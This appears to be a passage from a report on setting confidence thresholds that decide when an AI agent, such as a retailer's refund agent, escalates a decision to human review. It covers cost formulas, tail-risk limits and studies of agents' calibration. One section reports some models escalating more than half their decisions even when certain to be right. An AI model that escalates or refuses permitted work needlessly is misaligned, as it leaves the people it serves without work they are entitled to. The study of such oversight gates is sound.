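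If the agent instead understates its confidence by 0.03, it can report at most 0.97, so every medium and large refund goes to a reviewer. The retailer wastes at most €4 on each, but it gets no benefit from the agent on 50,000 requests a year.

Engineers can often correct a bias if they have past cases with known outcomes. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) fitted a correction to a model's stated confidence on factual questions and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. A bias may also differ between kinds of request. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The retailer already has three thresholds because its costs differ, so it can adjust each one for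 any bias in that kind of request.

### The refund agent at break-even

How much the agent will lose in a year depends on the threshold, how many requests exceed it, and by how much. The table assumes a coverage and a selective risk for each size of request, and the retailer would have to check these assumptions against past cases.

| Request | Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Requests without review | Expected loss | Reviews |
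|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.90 | 90% | 2% | 135,000 | €108,000 | 15,000 |
| Medium | 0.98 | 70% | 0.5% | 31,500 | €31,500 | 13,500 |
| Large | 0.998 | 20% | 0.1% | 1,000 | €2,000 | 4,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **167,500** | **€141,500** | **32,500** |

For small refunds, the selective risk is 2 per cent even though the threshold allows a 10 per cent chance of error, because the threshold applies to the least certain refund the agent may pay and most of the others are more certain. If all 167,500 refunds were exactly at their thresholds, each would have an expected loss of €4, for a total of €670,000.

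The reviews cost €130,000 and the expected loss is €141,500, for a total of €271,500. Reviewing every request would cost €800,000. If the assumptions are right, no other thresholds would give a lower total, but the expected loss is still 77 per cent over the budget. The formula balances the cost of errors against the cost of reviews and does not include the amount the board is willing to lose.

Small refunds now cause three-quarters of the loss. Large refunds caused the most loss when the agent had a 1 per cent error rate in every group, but the high threshold sends most of them to reviewers.

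### Adding the budget to the formula

If the retailer handled only one kind of request, it could raise the threshold just until the loss fit the budget. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a similar system, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to an expensive one if its confidence is too low. The cheapest solution is the lowest threshold that meets the error budget, because any higher threshold only adds cost.

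Many combinations of the retailer's three thresholds would bring the loss down to €80,000. The cheapest combination avoids the most loss per euro spent on reviews. A small refund at a confidence of 0.92 has an expected loss of €3.20, so a €4 review costs €1.25 per euro of loss avoided. A medium refund at 0.99 has an expected loss of €2, so a review costs €2 per euro avoided, and the gate should escalate the small refund first.

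A multiplier, written λ, applies this principle to all three groups at once. The retailer wants to minimise the cost of reviews plus the expected loss, while keeping the expected loss within the budget B. It adds a penalty of λ for every euro by which the expected loss exceeds B:

reviews + loss + λ × (loss − B) = reviews + (1 + λ) × loss − λB

The last term is the same whatever the gate decides, so it drops out. What remains is the original problem with every error cost multiplied by 1 + λ. The threshold becomes

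1 − c_r/((1 + λ) × c_e)

If λ is 0, this is the break-even rule. If λ is 0.5, a euro of loss counts as €1.50, and the agent may act only when the expected loss is below €4/1.5 = €2.67.

A higher λ gives a lower loss, so engineers can find the right value by trial. *ZEBRA* (2026), a method of dividing a budget among the stages of a task, uses bisection, which halves the range of possible values at each step. The retailer starts with λ = 0, where the loss is too high, and λ = 1, where it is lower than necessary. It then tries the midpoint, 0.5, where the loss is just within the budget.

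| Request | Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Requests without review | Expected loss | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.933 | 80% | 1.3% | 120,000 | €62,400 | 30,000 |
| Medium | 0.987 | 60% | 0.3% | 27,000 | €16,200 | 18,000 |
| Large | 0.9987 | 15% | 0.08% | 750 | €1,200 | 4,250 |
| **Total** | | | | **147,750** | **€79,800** | **52,250** |

These figures again rest on assumed coverage and selective risk. Raising the threshold can never increase coverage, but *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* notes that it does not always reduce selective risk. That depends on whether lower-confidence cases are more likely to be wrong.

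### The price of the budget

The stricter thresholds reduce the expected loss by €61,700 and add 19,750 reviews, which cost €79,000. Staying within the budget therefore raises the retailer's total annual cost by €17,300, from €271,500 to €288,800.

The multiplier, which economists call the shadow price of the budget, measures the net saving from a small increase in the budget. At λ = 0.5, permitting one more euro of loss would save €1.50 in reviews, a net gain of 50 cents. Raising the budget from €80,000 to €81,000 would therefore save about €500 a year. Lei and colleagues use the same equivalence between a budget and a price in the other direction, replacing a shared budget for handling wrongly refused questions with a fixed penalty for each refusal.

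One reason for management to accept the extra €17,300 a year is that the error costs are uncertain. With λ = 0.5, the gate uses error costs of €60, €300 and €3,000, all within the ranges that the retailer's staff estimated. If the true costs are that high, the stricter thresholds are the cheapest and the budget adds no cost. If management is confident in the lower estimates, it can cite the €17,300 to the board as an argument for a larger budget.

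Because the expected loss is only €200 below the €80,000 limit, the actual loss would exceed the limit by chance in a little under half of all years. To exceed it less often, the retailer can lower the expected loss that the thresholds target to €75,000.

### When one error leads to another

The formula treats each request separately and assumes that an error costs the same however many other actions the agent takes without review. That assumption fails if the agent relies on its own earlier work. For example, it might wrongly record a returned lamp as undamaged and later use that record to refuse another customer's claim.

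*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with an expected harm of h × (1 + βa) for each unreviewed action, where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews and β is how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action is then

(1 − a) × c_r + a × h × (1 + βa)

and the lowest cost is at a = (c_r − h)/(2βh), provided that this is between 0 and 1. If h is a third of the review cost and β is about 1.3, the company should leave 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. If errors did not spread, it would review nothing, because the harm from each action would always be less than the cost of a review.

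The model uses one average harm for all actions, so it gives the share of actions to review but not which ones the gate should select. The retailer still needs confidence scores for that. To account for errors that spread, the retailer can include their later consequences in c_e and recalculate c_e whenever the agent starts to handle many more requests alone.

### Rare, large losses

A low expected loss per action can hide the risk of a rare, large loss. Suppose the shop's voucher agent sometimes creates a €10 code that anyone can use, so each voucher has a 1 in 50,000 chance of spreading online and costing the retailer €100,000. The expected loss per voucher is €2, less than the cost of a review, so the agent may send every voucher without review. If it sends 5,000 a year, the chance of at least one €100,000 loss that year is about 10 per cent.

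The €50,000 voucher budget does not reveal the problem either, because the expected loss from these codes is only €10,000 a year. To catch such losses, *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures only the worst outcomes, weights the worst of those most heavily, and requires the result to fit within a budget shared by all steps of a task. Even without this weighting, the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes would average €20,000 per voucher, compared with €2 across all outcomes.

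A simpler remedy is to add a second limit, on the probability of serious harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, use one for agents that rely on facts stored in earlier sessions, such as a customer's address. Their gate allows an action only if it passes both of these tests:

- The expected loss is no more than a limit δ, and no more than the cost of declining.
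- The probability of losing more than δ is no more than ε.

In the main experiments, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.05 and the penalty for declining is 1. An action with a 20 per cent chance of losing 2 units has an expected loss of 0.4, so it passes the first test. It fails the second because 20 per cent is above the 5 per cent limit set by ε.

The retailer can use a separate, higher amount to define serious harm and derive ε from a yearly limit on the chance of that harm. If it accepts a 1 in 100 chance per year of losing more than €50,000 on a single voucher, and the agent sends 5,000 vouchers a year, ε is 0.01/5,000, or 1 in 500,000. The voucher's 1 in 50,000 chance is ten times ε, so the gate would escalate the voucher. An ε of 0.05 would be useless here because it would permit a serious loss on one voucher in 20.

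Confirming a probability of 1 in 500,000 would take about 1.5 million vouchers without a leak. As with customer data, a preventive control is more practical, such as having the voucher system create codes that each work for only one customer. The second limit is still useful because it makes the retailer look for such causes.

For refunds, the largest loss in the retailer's estimates is a €10,000 settlement, which follows about 4 per cent of errors on large requests. With 750 unreviewed large refunds a year and a selective risk of 0.08 per cent, the retailer would expect one such settlement about every 42 years. It may decide that this risk needs no further limit.

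Raising λ is a poor substitute for a limit on serious harm. The retailer would need a λ above 1 to escalate the voucher, but the gate would then also escalate every small refund with a confidence below 0.95. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated navigation among many hazards. Tightening the cost constraint made the agents much worse at their task without bringing their worst outcomes into the safe range. Four families of stronger constraints also failed, including some aimed directly at rare large costs. Those experiments trained agents to avoid harm, which is harder than stopping a known type of action at a gate.

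The retailer still needs its running total and its bad-year cap of €400,000, because a limit on single actions misses small errors that repeat.

### Gathering more information first

The agent can sometimes reduce its uncertainty before an action reaches the gate, for example by asking a customer for a photo of the broken lamp or looking up the courier's delivery record. Each check has to be worth the time it takes and the annoyance it may cause the customer.

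Ding and colleagues study a simple case in which a model can answer a question immediately or look up information first. Looking something up multiplies the value of a correct answer by γ, a number below 1 that accounts for the delay. The model should look it up if γ times its chance of being right afterwards is at least its chance of being right now. If γ is 0.9 and a search would raise the chance from 60 to 80 per cent, the model should search, because 0.9 × 80 is 72, which is more than 60. If the same search would raise the chance from 75 to 80 per cent, the model should answer immediately.

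A check helps only if some possible result would change the gate's decision. Wang and colleagues point out that new information does not reduce the average loss from an action that will go ahead anyway.

Suppose a photo costs the retailer €0.50 in handling and inconvenience, and is right 80 per cent of the time for both valid and invalid claims. The agent has 0.99 confidence in each of three refunds of different sizes. A photo that supports the claim reduces the chance of error from 1 per cent to about 0.25 per cent, and one that contradicts it raises it to about 3.9 per cent.

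| Request | Expected loss without photo | If the photo supports the claim | If the photo contradicts it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €0.40 | €0.10 | €1.55 | Pay without a photo |
| Medium | €2.00 | €0.50 | €7.77 | Ask for a photo |
| Large | €20.00 | €5.04 | €77.67 | Escalate without a photo |

For the small refund, the expected loss stays below €4 whatever the photo shows, so the agent should pay immediately. For the large refund, it stays above €4, so the agent should send the request straight to a reviewer. The agent should ask for a photo only for the medium refund, then pay if the photo supports the claim and escalate if it does not. This costs €1.72 on average, including the photo, compared with €2.00 for paying immediately.

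A gate that required a photo whenever confidence was below a fixed level would treat all three refunds alike. Wang and colleagues proved that, with an imperfect check, raising the potential loss can change the decision about the same uncertain fact from "act" to "check" and then to "decline". In their simulations, their gate ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 per cent of the medium-loss cases and 62.8 per cent of the high-loss cases. It allowed harmful actions in none of the high-loss cases but in 64.2 per cent of the medium-loss cases, the same rate as a version that did not account for the size of the loss.

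In the main test environment, the gate spent 33.9 per cent less on checks than a version that chose all its checks in advance, and neither version approved a harmful action. In a second environment, the gate spent 21.3 per cent less, but 7.9 per cent of cases ended in a harmful action it had approved, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks than with the fixed checks.

Evaluating one check at a time can also miss useful combinations. A photo or the courier's record alone might not justify a large refund, but the two together could. When Wang and colleagues let the gate evaluate pairs of checks, the share of safe actions it allowed rose from 17 to 100 per cent, with no harmful actions in either case. The average cost of checking rose from 0.059 to 1.213 units, because the gate had previously declined most actions without checking anything.

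## How well agents' confidence predicts success in multi-step tasks

With the loss budget included, the European shop's thresholds run from 0.933 for small refunds to 0.9987 for large ones. They work only if the agent's confidence is accurate to a percentage point or better, and published tests show agents' own estimates are seldom that accurate. In one test, coding agents predicted success on 61 to 77 per cent of their tasks but solved only 22 to 35 per cent. Statistical predictors that learn from past runs usually do better, but some fail badly when the tasks change.

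### Where a confidence figure comes from

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 papers and compares methods by the access and computing they need. Four sources are common.

| Source | Method | Requirement | Weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage with each action | Only the model's text | Figures tend to be high and round |
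| Token probabilities | Average the probabilities of the words the model wrote | Access to those probabilities | Mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording |
| Agreement between samples | Repeat the request and count matching results | Several times the computing | Actions are hard to compare and may have real effects |
| Trained predictor | Fit a statistical model to past runs | Runs with known outcomes | May fail on new kinds of task |

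Stated confidence is the easiest confidence measure to collect, because the agent only has to add one line with a percentage to each proposed action. However, that percentage is generated text, and it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

A language model writes text in fragments called tokens, assigning a probability to each possible next token. A low token probability can mean that the model lacks a fact, or only that there are several ways to phrase it. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning.

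Sampling avoids this problem if engineers group the answers by meaning. If eight out of ten runs on the broken lamp propose a $60 refund, the confidence is 0.8. The number of model calls grows with the length of the task, so taking five samples at each of 20 steps requires 100 calls. The retailer can sample only the proposals, because repeating the whole task would pay the customer several times. Actions are also harder to compare than answers, because different database queries can return the same records, and identical requests can have different effects if the data changed in between.

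A trained predictor can combine all these signals with facts about the request, such as its amount. It needs past cases in which someone has established whether the agent was right.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

Researchers commonly use expected calibration error and the Brier score to measure how well an agent's confidence predicts success. To calculate expected calibration error, they group predictions with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better on both measures.

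AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

Suppose the agent handles four refunds and gets the first two right and the last two wrong. The table compares three sets of confidence figures for these refunds.

| Confidence in the four refunds | Calibration error | Brier score | Ranking accuracy |
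|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.475 | 0.466 | 1.0 |
| Constant: 0.50 for each | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Recalibrated: 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The agent's own figures rank every correct refund above every incorrect one, but they are so badly calibrated that a gate with a threshold of 0.95 would pay all four refunds, including the two incorrect ones. The constant figure of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated because half the refunds are correct, but it doesn't distinguish the correct refunds from the incorrect ones. Recalibration keeps the agent's ranking and replaces its figures with realistic ones. The retailer could instead keep the agent's figures and use past cases to raise the threshold to 0.975.

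Neither remedy works if the agent's confidence scores are no lower for wrong refunds than for correct ones. Ranking accuracy therefore matters more than calibration error in the experiments that follow, although calibration error usually gets more attention.

### Why confidence in each step is not confidence in the task

An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step will complete 20 independent steps without error 82 per cent of the time, because 0.99^20 = 0.82. It will complete 50 steps without error 61 per cent of the time. The agent would have to be right 99.9 per cent of the time at each step to have a 98 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without error.

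A gate that checks confidence in only one step can underestimate risk, even in a short episode. Suppose the refund agent has 0.99 confidence that it found the right order, 0.97 that it read the returns policy correctly, 0.95 that the photo shows a broken lamp and 0.99 that it calculated the amount correctly. The last figure is above the threshold for medium refunds. But if the four steps are independent, the chance that the payment is correct is only about 0.90, and the expected loss on a medium refund is about €19. The gate should use the probability that the payment is correct, which depends on every step before it but not on the email sent afterwards.

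Even if an agent is perfectly calibrated at every step, multiplying its confidence in each step gives the true chance of completing the task only if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, and the agent correctly reports 50 per cent confidence in each, so the product is 25 per cent. The true chance of completing the task is 50 per cent if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

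For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each have a 0.9 probability of success and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855. Multiplying the step probabilities therefore underestimates the chance of overall success when outcomes are positively correlated. Correlated errors tend to occur in the same episodes, which leaves more episodes error-free. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order will probably also get the amount and the address wrong.

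Lin and colleagues measured this effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49 per cent chance of no errors, but 62 per cent of runs had none. Over 50 steps, the same calculation gave 14 per cent, but 27 per cent of runs had no errors.

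Agents' reported confidence is also usually too high, which pushes the product the other way. When each step's confidence is slightly too high, the product can be much too high. In a test with chains of four maths or trivia questions, calibration errors grew from 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions to between 0.36 and 0.53 on whole chains. In the one set of chains with a measurable correlation between errors, overconfidence shifted the product by about 0.47, while the correlation shifted it by only about 0.05. If a product greatly overstates an agent's success, engineers should look for overconfident steps first.

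The calculation also assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, but an agent that opens the wrong order may notice and go back. For agents that can correct their mistakes, it is better for the retailer to estimate the chance of a correct payment directly from complete episodes with known outcomes.

### Stated confidence in runs of up to 50 steps

A fair test of an agent's confidence compares it with a simple predictor of success, such as the number of steps taken so far. Lin and colleagues had agents state, at each step, the probability that the whole task would succeed, then checked whether these estimates predicted the outcome better than the step count did.

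Two of the agents answered the same 300 questions, which required facts from several articles, with at most six steps per question. Two others worked in the simulated household with a limit of 50 steps. The gaps in the table are stated confidence minus success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Tasks completed | Early gap | Late gap | Better ranking |
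|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 | +29 | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 | +61 | Stated confidence |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −12 | +42 | Step count |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30 | +83 | Step count |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs. The estimate of Gemini's late overconfidence is based on only 13 measurements, but the household figures come from 512 runs by Qwen and 416 by Llama.

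The step count predicted success well in the household tasks because failing agents kept going until they reached the limit. Qwen completed the easiest type of task 97 per cent of the time and took 16 steps on average. It completed the hardest type 13.5 per cent of the time and took 46 steps. The retailer can use the same signal at no cost by escalating any refund that takes far more look-ups than usual, whatever confidence the agent states.

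An average over all steps can hide late overconfidence. If an agent understates its chances by 5 points in 900 early measurements and overstates them by 45 points in 100 late ones, its average confidence will equal its success rate. Similarly, Qwen2.5-32B's gap between confidence and success rate moved from −17 points at the first step to +32 at the sixth, while its calibration error over all steps was a moderate 0.125. A standard recalibration reduced that error to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. The retailer should therefore check calibration separately at the point where the agent proposes a payment, instead of across all its steps.

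Llama's results show why calibration error should be read alongside a ranking measure. Its stated confidence had a ranking accuracy of 0.293, so failed runs tended to have higher confidence than successful ones. Recalibration could not reverse this order, so it gave nearly every run the same low confidence. Although the calibration error fell below 0.001, the recalibrated scores were useless for choosing which runs to stop.

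The household runs also show that a warning has to come early. The first wrong step came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's, and both models stated an average confidence of more than 0.84 at that step. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. Even so, no more than one in ten succeeded, because the agents had used too many steps recovering.

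Confidence halfway through a task may not reliably predict the outcome. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents that search for information over long periods. In some runs, an agent with low confidence avoided failure by switching to a new line of search, and in others, high confidence did not lead to success. Better instructions may make agents' estimates more accurate. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents on average overestimated their own scores on long, specialised tasks, but the error fell sharply when they had more information about the procedure to follow.

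The 50-step results come from small open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues tested a leading commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on the short question tasks. On those tasks, it was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, but its calibration error was twice as high, at 0.248, so a more capable agent is not necessarily better at predicting its own success.

### Coding agents that expected to succeed

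*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three larger models on harder tasks, using 100 software repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The repairs changed an average of 107 lines across four files. A second copy of each model estimated the probability of success before the work began, during it, or after seeing the finished repair.

| Model | Repairs that worked | Average prediction afterwards | Ranking before work | Ranking afterwards |
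|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were worse at ranking successes above failures after seeing the finished repair, though the differences are too small to be statistically reliable with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair draws attention away from how difficult the task was. In one case, a model first estimated a 45 per cent chance of success because it did not know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82 per cent after seeing a tidy repair, but the repair failed.

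Confidence estimates made during the work were no better at warning of failure. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at the three-quarter point. It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a company that escalated when confidence fell would have interrupted successful runs as well as failing ones.

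Asking the model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but raised the cost of each estimate from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the new question lowered confidence in good and bad repairs by almost the same amount. Ordinary recalibration reduced the error to 0.01 with no extra model calls. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the bad repairs, which would help distinguish them from good ones, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

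Agreement between different models was a poor guide to success too. Before starting work, all three models agreed on whether they would succeed on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. The models nearly always predicted success together. A retailer that treated three matching predictions as strong evidence would pay for three models and gain very little.

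Kaddour and colleagues also found that the models were not overconfident merely because they favoured their own work. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than those of another company's model, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident whichever model had written the repair.

The estimating agents could read the code but not run it, which put them at a disadvantage compared with a real agent that can test its own work. Stronger models have replaced all three since February 2026, so the exact gaps may be out of date.

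Newer models still fall short on real work, so a company needs to know when to check their work. The research group Epoch AI tries out models on its own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

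### Predictors that learn from past runs

A company with records of past runs can use them to estimate an agent's chance of success without asking the agent how confident it is. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) collected the token probabilities from every step of an agent's run and summarised them in 48 numbers, such as how much confidence changed between steps and how uncertain the last step was. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to convert these numbers into a probability of success.

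The predictor was tested on eight sets of tasks. The results below compare the agent's stated confidence with a version of the predictor that uses only the most useful of the 48 numbers.

| Task | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, trained | Ranking, stated | Ranking, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
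| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The predictor improved both measures on all three tasks. On the hardest questions, the calibration error fell almost to zero, but the ranking barely improved. Most of the calibration gain must have come from lowering confidence on all of these questions, which the agent usually got wrong. On the science questions, a much simpler method that rescaled the last step's token probabilities reduced the error to 0.139, not far from the predictor's 0.102.

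Zhang and colleagues' predictor was sometimes poorly calibrated on kinds of tasks it hadn't been trained on. When trained on simple factual questions, it worked well on questions that combine several facts, with a calibration error of 0.070. Its error on graduate-level science was 0.304, three times that of a predictor trained on science questions. A predictor trained on multiple-choice reasoning had an error of 0.504 on the hard expert questions, compared with 0.031 for one trained on those questions.

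Training on a wider range of tasks reduced error. A predictor trained on seven of the task sets had an error of 0.118 on the eighth, GAIA, a test of general assistants. One trained directly on GAIA had a higher error of 0.142 but was better at ranking successes above failures. The retailer could start with a general predictor, but it would have to test the predictor on each type of refund and replace it once there were enough local cases.

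Most of these tasks are questions with a single answer, and the models, which include GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, are old by the standards of late 2026. Another AI model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts 90 to 95 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough for comparing methods but not for checking a threshold of 0.987, because the grades could be wrong more often than the refunds.

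### Training the agent to predict its own failure

Instead of using a separate predictor, developers can train the agent itself to estimate its chance of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The agent stated its confidence c at each step, and part of its reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the whole episode succeeded and 0 if it failed. A stated confidence of 0.8 gave a reward of 0.96 after a success and 0.36 after a failure. On average, this part of the reward is highest when the agent states the true probability of success.

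The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Training on recorded runs from three simulated environments raised its ranking accuracy from about chance (0.46–0.58) to 0.68–0.85. Steps in the top tenth by confidence belonged to successful episodes about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79–0.86 and beat the trained agent in two of the three environments.

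Hathidara then trained the agent live in the simulated household. Across four versions of the reward, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its average confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while only about 6 per cent of steps belonged to successful episodes. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20 per cent.

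The study also compared several attempts at the same task. After training, the agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail, even at its first step. Before training, it had stated exactly 50 per cent confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check. Training did not make the agent reliably better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. In a second environment, a text adventure called TextWorld, training improved this ability in the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full episode.

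An agent with this training might learn that claims about damaged furniture are harder than claims about late deliveries, but the retailer can get much of that information from a table of past error rates by type of request. The retailer would like to know which furniture claim the agent has misread today, and the evidence that training helps with this is weak.

Knowing which tasks are hard could still help a company decide which work to attempt first, though it would not justify letting payments through without review. Among the 10 per cent of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful episodes rose from 49 per cent before training to between 56 and 66 per cent afterwards.

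### Passing confidence from one agent to another

Some companies divide a task between agents. At the retailer, one agent might examine the evidence and report that a lamp arrived broken, and another might decide on the refund. The second agent usually receives the conclusion with no indication of how reliable it is.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents to send a probability with each report. The researchers read this number from the probabilities the model assigned to two special tokens, instead of asking for a written percentage, and trained it against the correct answers. The receiving agent then learned to take it into account. They tested the system on questions that required several searches, and on logic and maths problems where one agent reviewed another's answer.

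Pairs of agents that did not pass a confidence score between them got 47.5 per cent of the search questions right, compared with 50.5 per cent for a single agent. Pairs that passed a calibrated score got 59 per cent right. To check that the score itself made the difference, Fan and colleagues hid it or replaced it with a random one.

| Confidence the second agent received | Search questions correct | Maths problems correct |
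|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Hidden | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| Random | 49.3% | 73.1% |

In maths, hiding the first agent's confidence figure had little effect on the second agent, which could check the working. Replacing the figure with a random number did more harm, because the second agent relied on it. Uncalibrated confidence was also worse than none in a version of the search task where two agents reported to a third. The group got 51.8 per cent right without the part of the training that calibrated the figures, compared with 54.8 per cent when agents exchanged no confidence figures. If the retailer can't check the calibration of the first agent's figure, it is safer not to pass it on.

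The agents did worse on longer chains, answering only 20 per cent of questions correctly when there were three handoffs in a row. Their Brier score was 0.174, far better than the 0.674 of agents trained without confidence. But anyone who knew the success rate could have scored slightly better, about 0.16, by predicting 20 per cent every time. The agents' confidence still had a ranking accuracy of 0.76, so it helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration could have improved the Brier score.

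When the system answered only the 20 per cent of questions it was most confident about, it got between 86 and 97 per cent right, depending on the task. Even a 3 per cent error rate would cost the retailer an average of €6 per medium refund, more than the €4 cost of a review. These agents used Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

### Letting the model decide when to escalate

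A company could skip the confidence figure and tell the agent to ask for help when it is unsure. Whether the agent asks then depends on its estimate of its own accuracy and on how much certainty it requires. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured both in the eight models, whose implicit thresholds ranged from 53 per cent to over 100 per cent.

The experiments used records of real decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan and whether readers found a comment toxic. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate it. In most tests it also received a hint with a known accuracy, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a high credit score got their loans. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which a line fitted to the model's choices reaches 50 per cent escalation. A threshold above 100 per cent means the model would escalate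 more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right.

A model's size or maker did not predict its threshold. GPT-5-nano required about 91 per cent accuracy before it preferred to act, while the larger GPT-5-mini required 53 per cent. The larger Qwen3.5 model was more cautious than the smaller one, at 81 per cent compared with 56. A retailer that upgrades its agent to a larger model in the same family could therefore see far more or far fewer escalations without changing its instructions.

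To estimate how accurate each model thought it was, the researchers measured how often it escalated without the hint, then found the accuracy at which it had escalated equally often with a hint. By this indirect measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80 per cent, close to its actual average of 78, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments.

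DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75 per cent the right confidence threshold for acting. They also let the models reason for longer before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
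| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs made almost no difference to Qwen unless it also had time to reason. Even with stated costs and time to reason, GPT-5-mini made the more expensive choice about one time in eight, although the hint supplied the accuracy and left only a short calculation.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) removed nearly all of these mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions that calculated the error rate from the accuracy given in the hint, multiplied it by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in at least 98 per cent of cases in every test, including film recommendations, which were not part of its training.

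The fine-tuned model had learned to do the calculation but not to estimate its own accuracy. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and calculated correctly from that. Its overall score fell to about 84 per cent. It was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time when the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation, which was where the exact accuracy mattered most.

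All of these were single yes-or-no decisions, made mostly by small or older models, so errors could not accumulate as they do in a long task. A refund agent that has to find an order, read a policy and judge a photo has more ways to misjudge itself, and it gets no hint stating its accuracy. The gate can do the arithmetic without any training, but the retailer has to supply the probability that the agent is right, using its own past refunds.

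## Setting and validating a threshold on logged cases

If an agent's confidence scores are too high but still rank its decisions well, a company can set the threshold by counting errors in past cases. The European shop can have the agent propose decisions on old refund requests, without paying anyone, and record its confidence score for each. Staff then determine whether each proposal was right. From these labelled cases, the shop can count the errors it would have made at any threshold, so it doesn't have to assume that a score of 0.99 means a 1 per cent chance of error.

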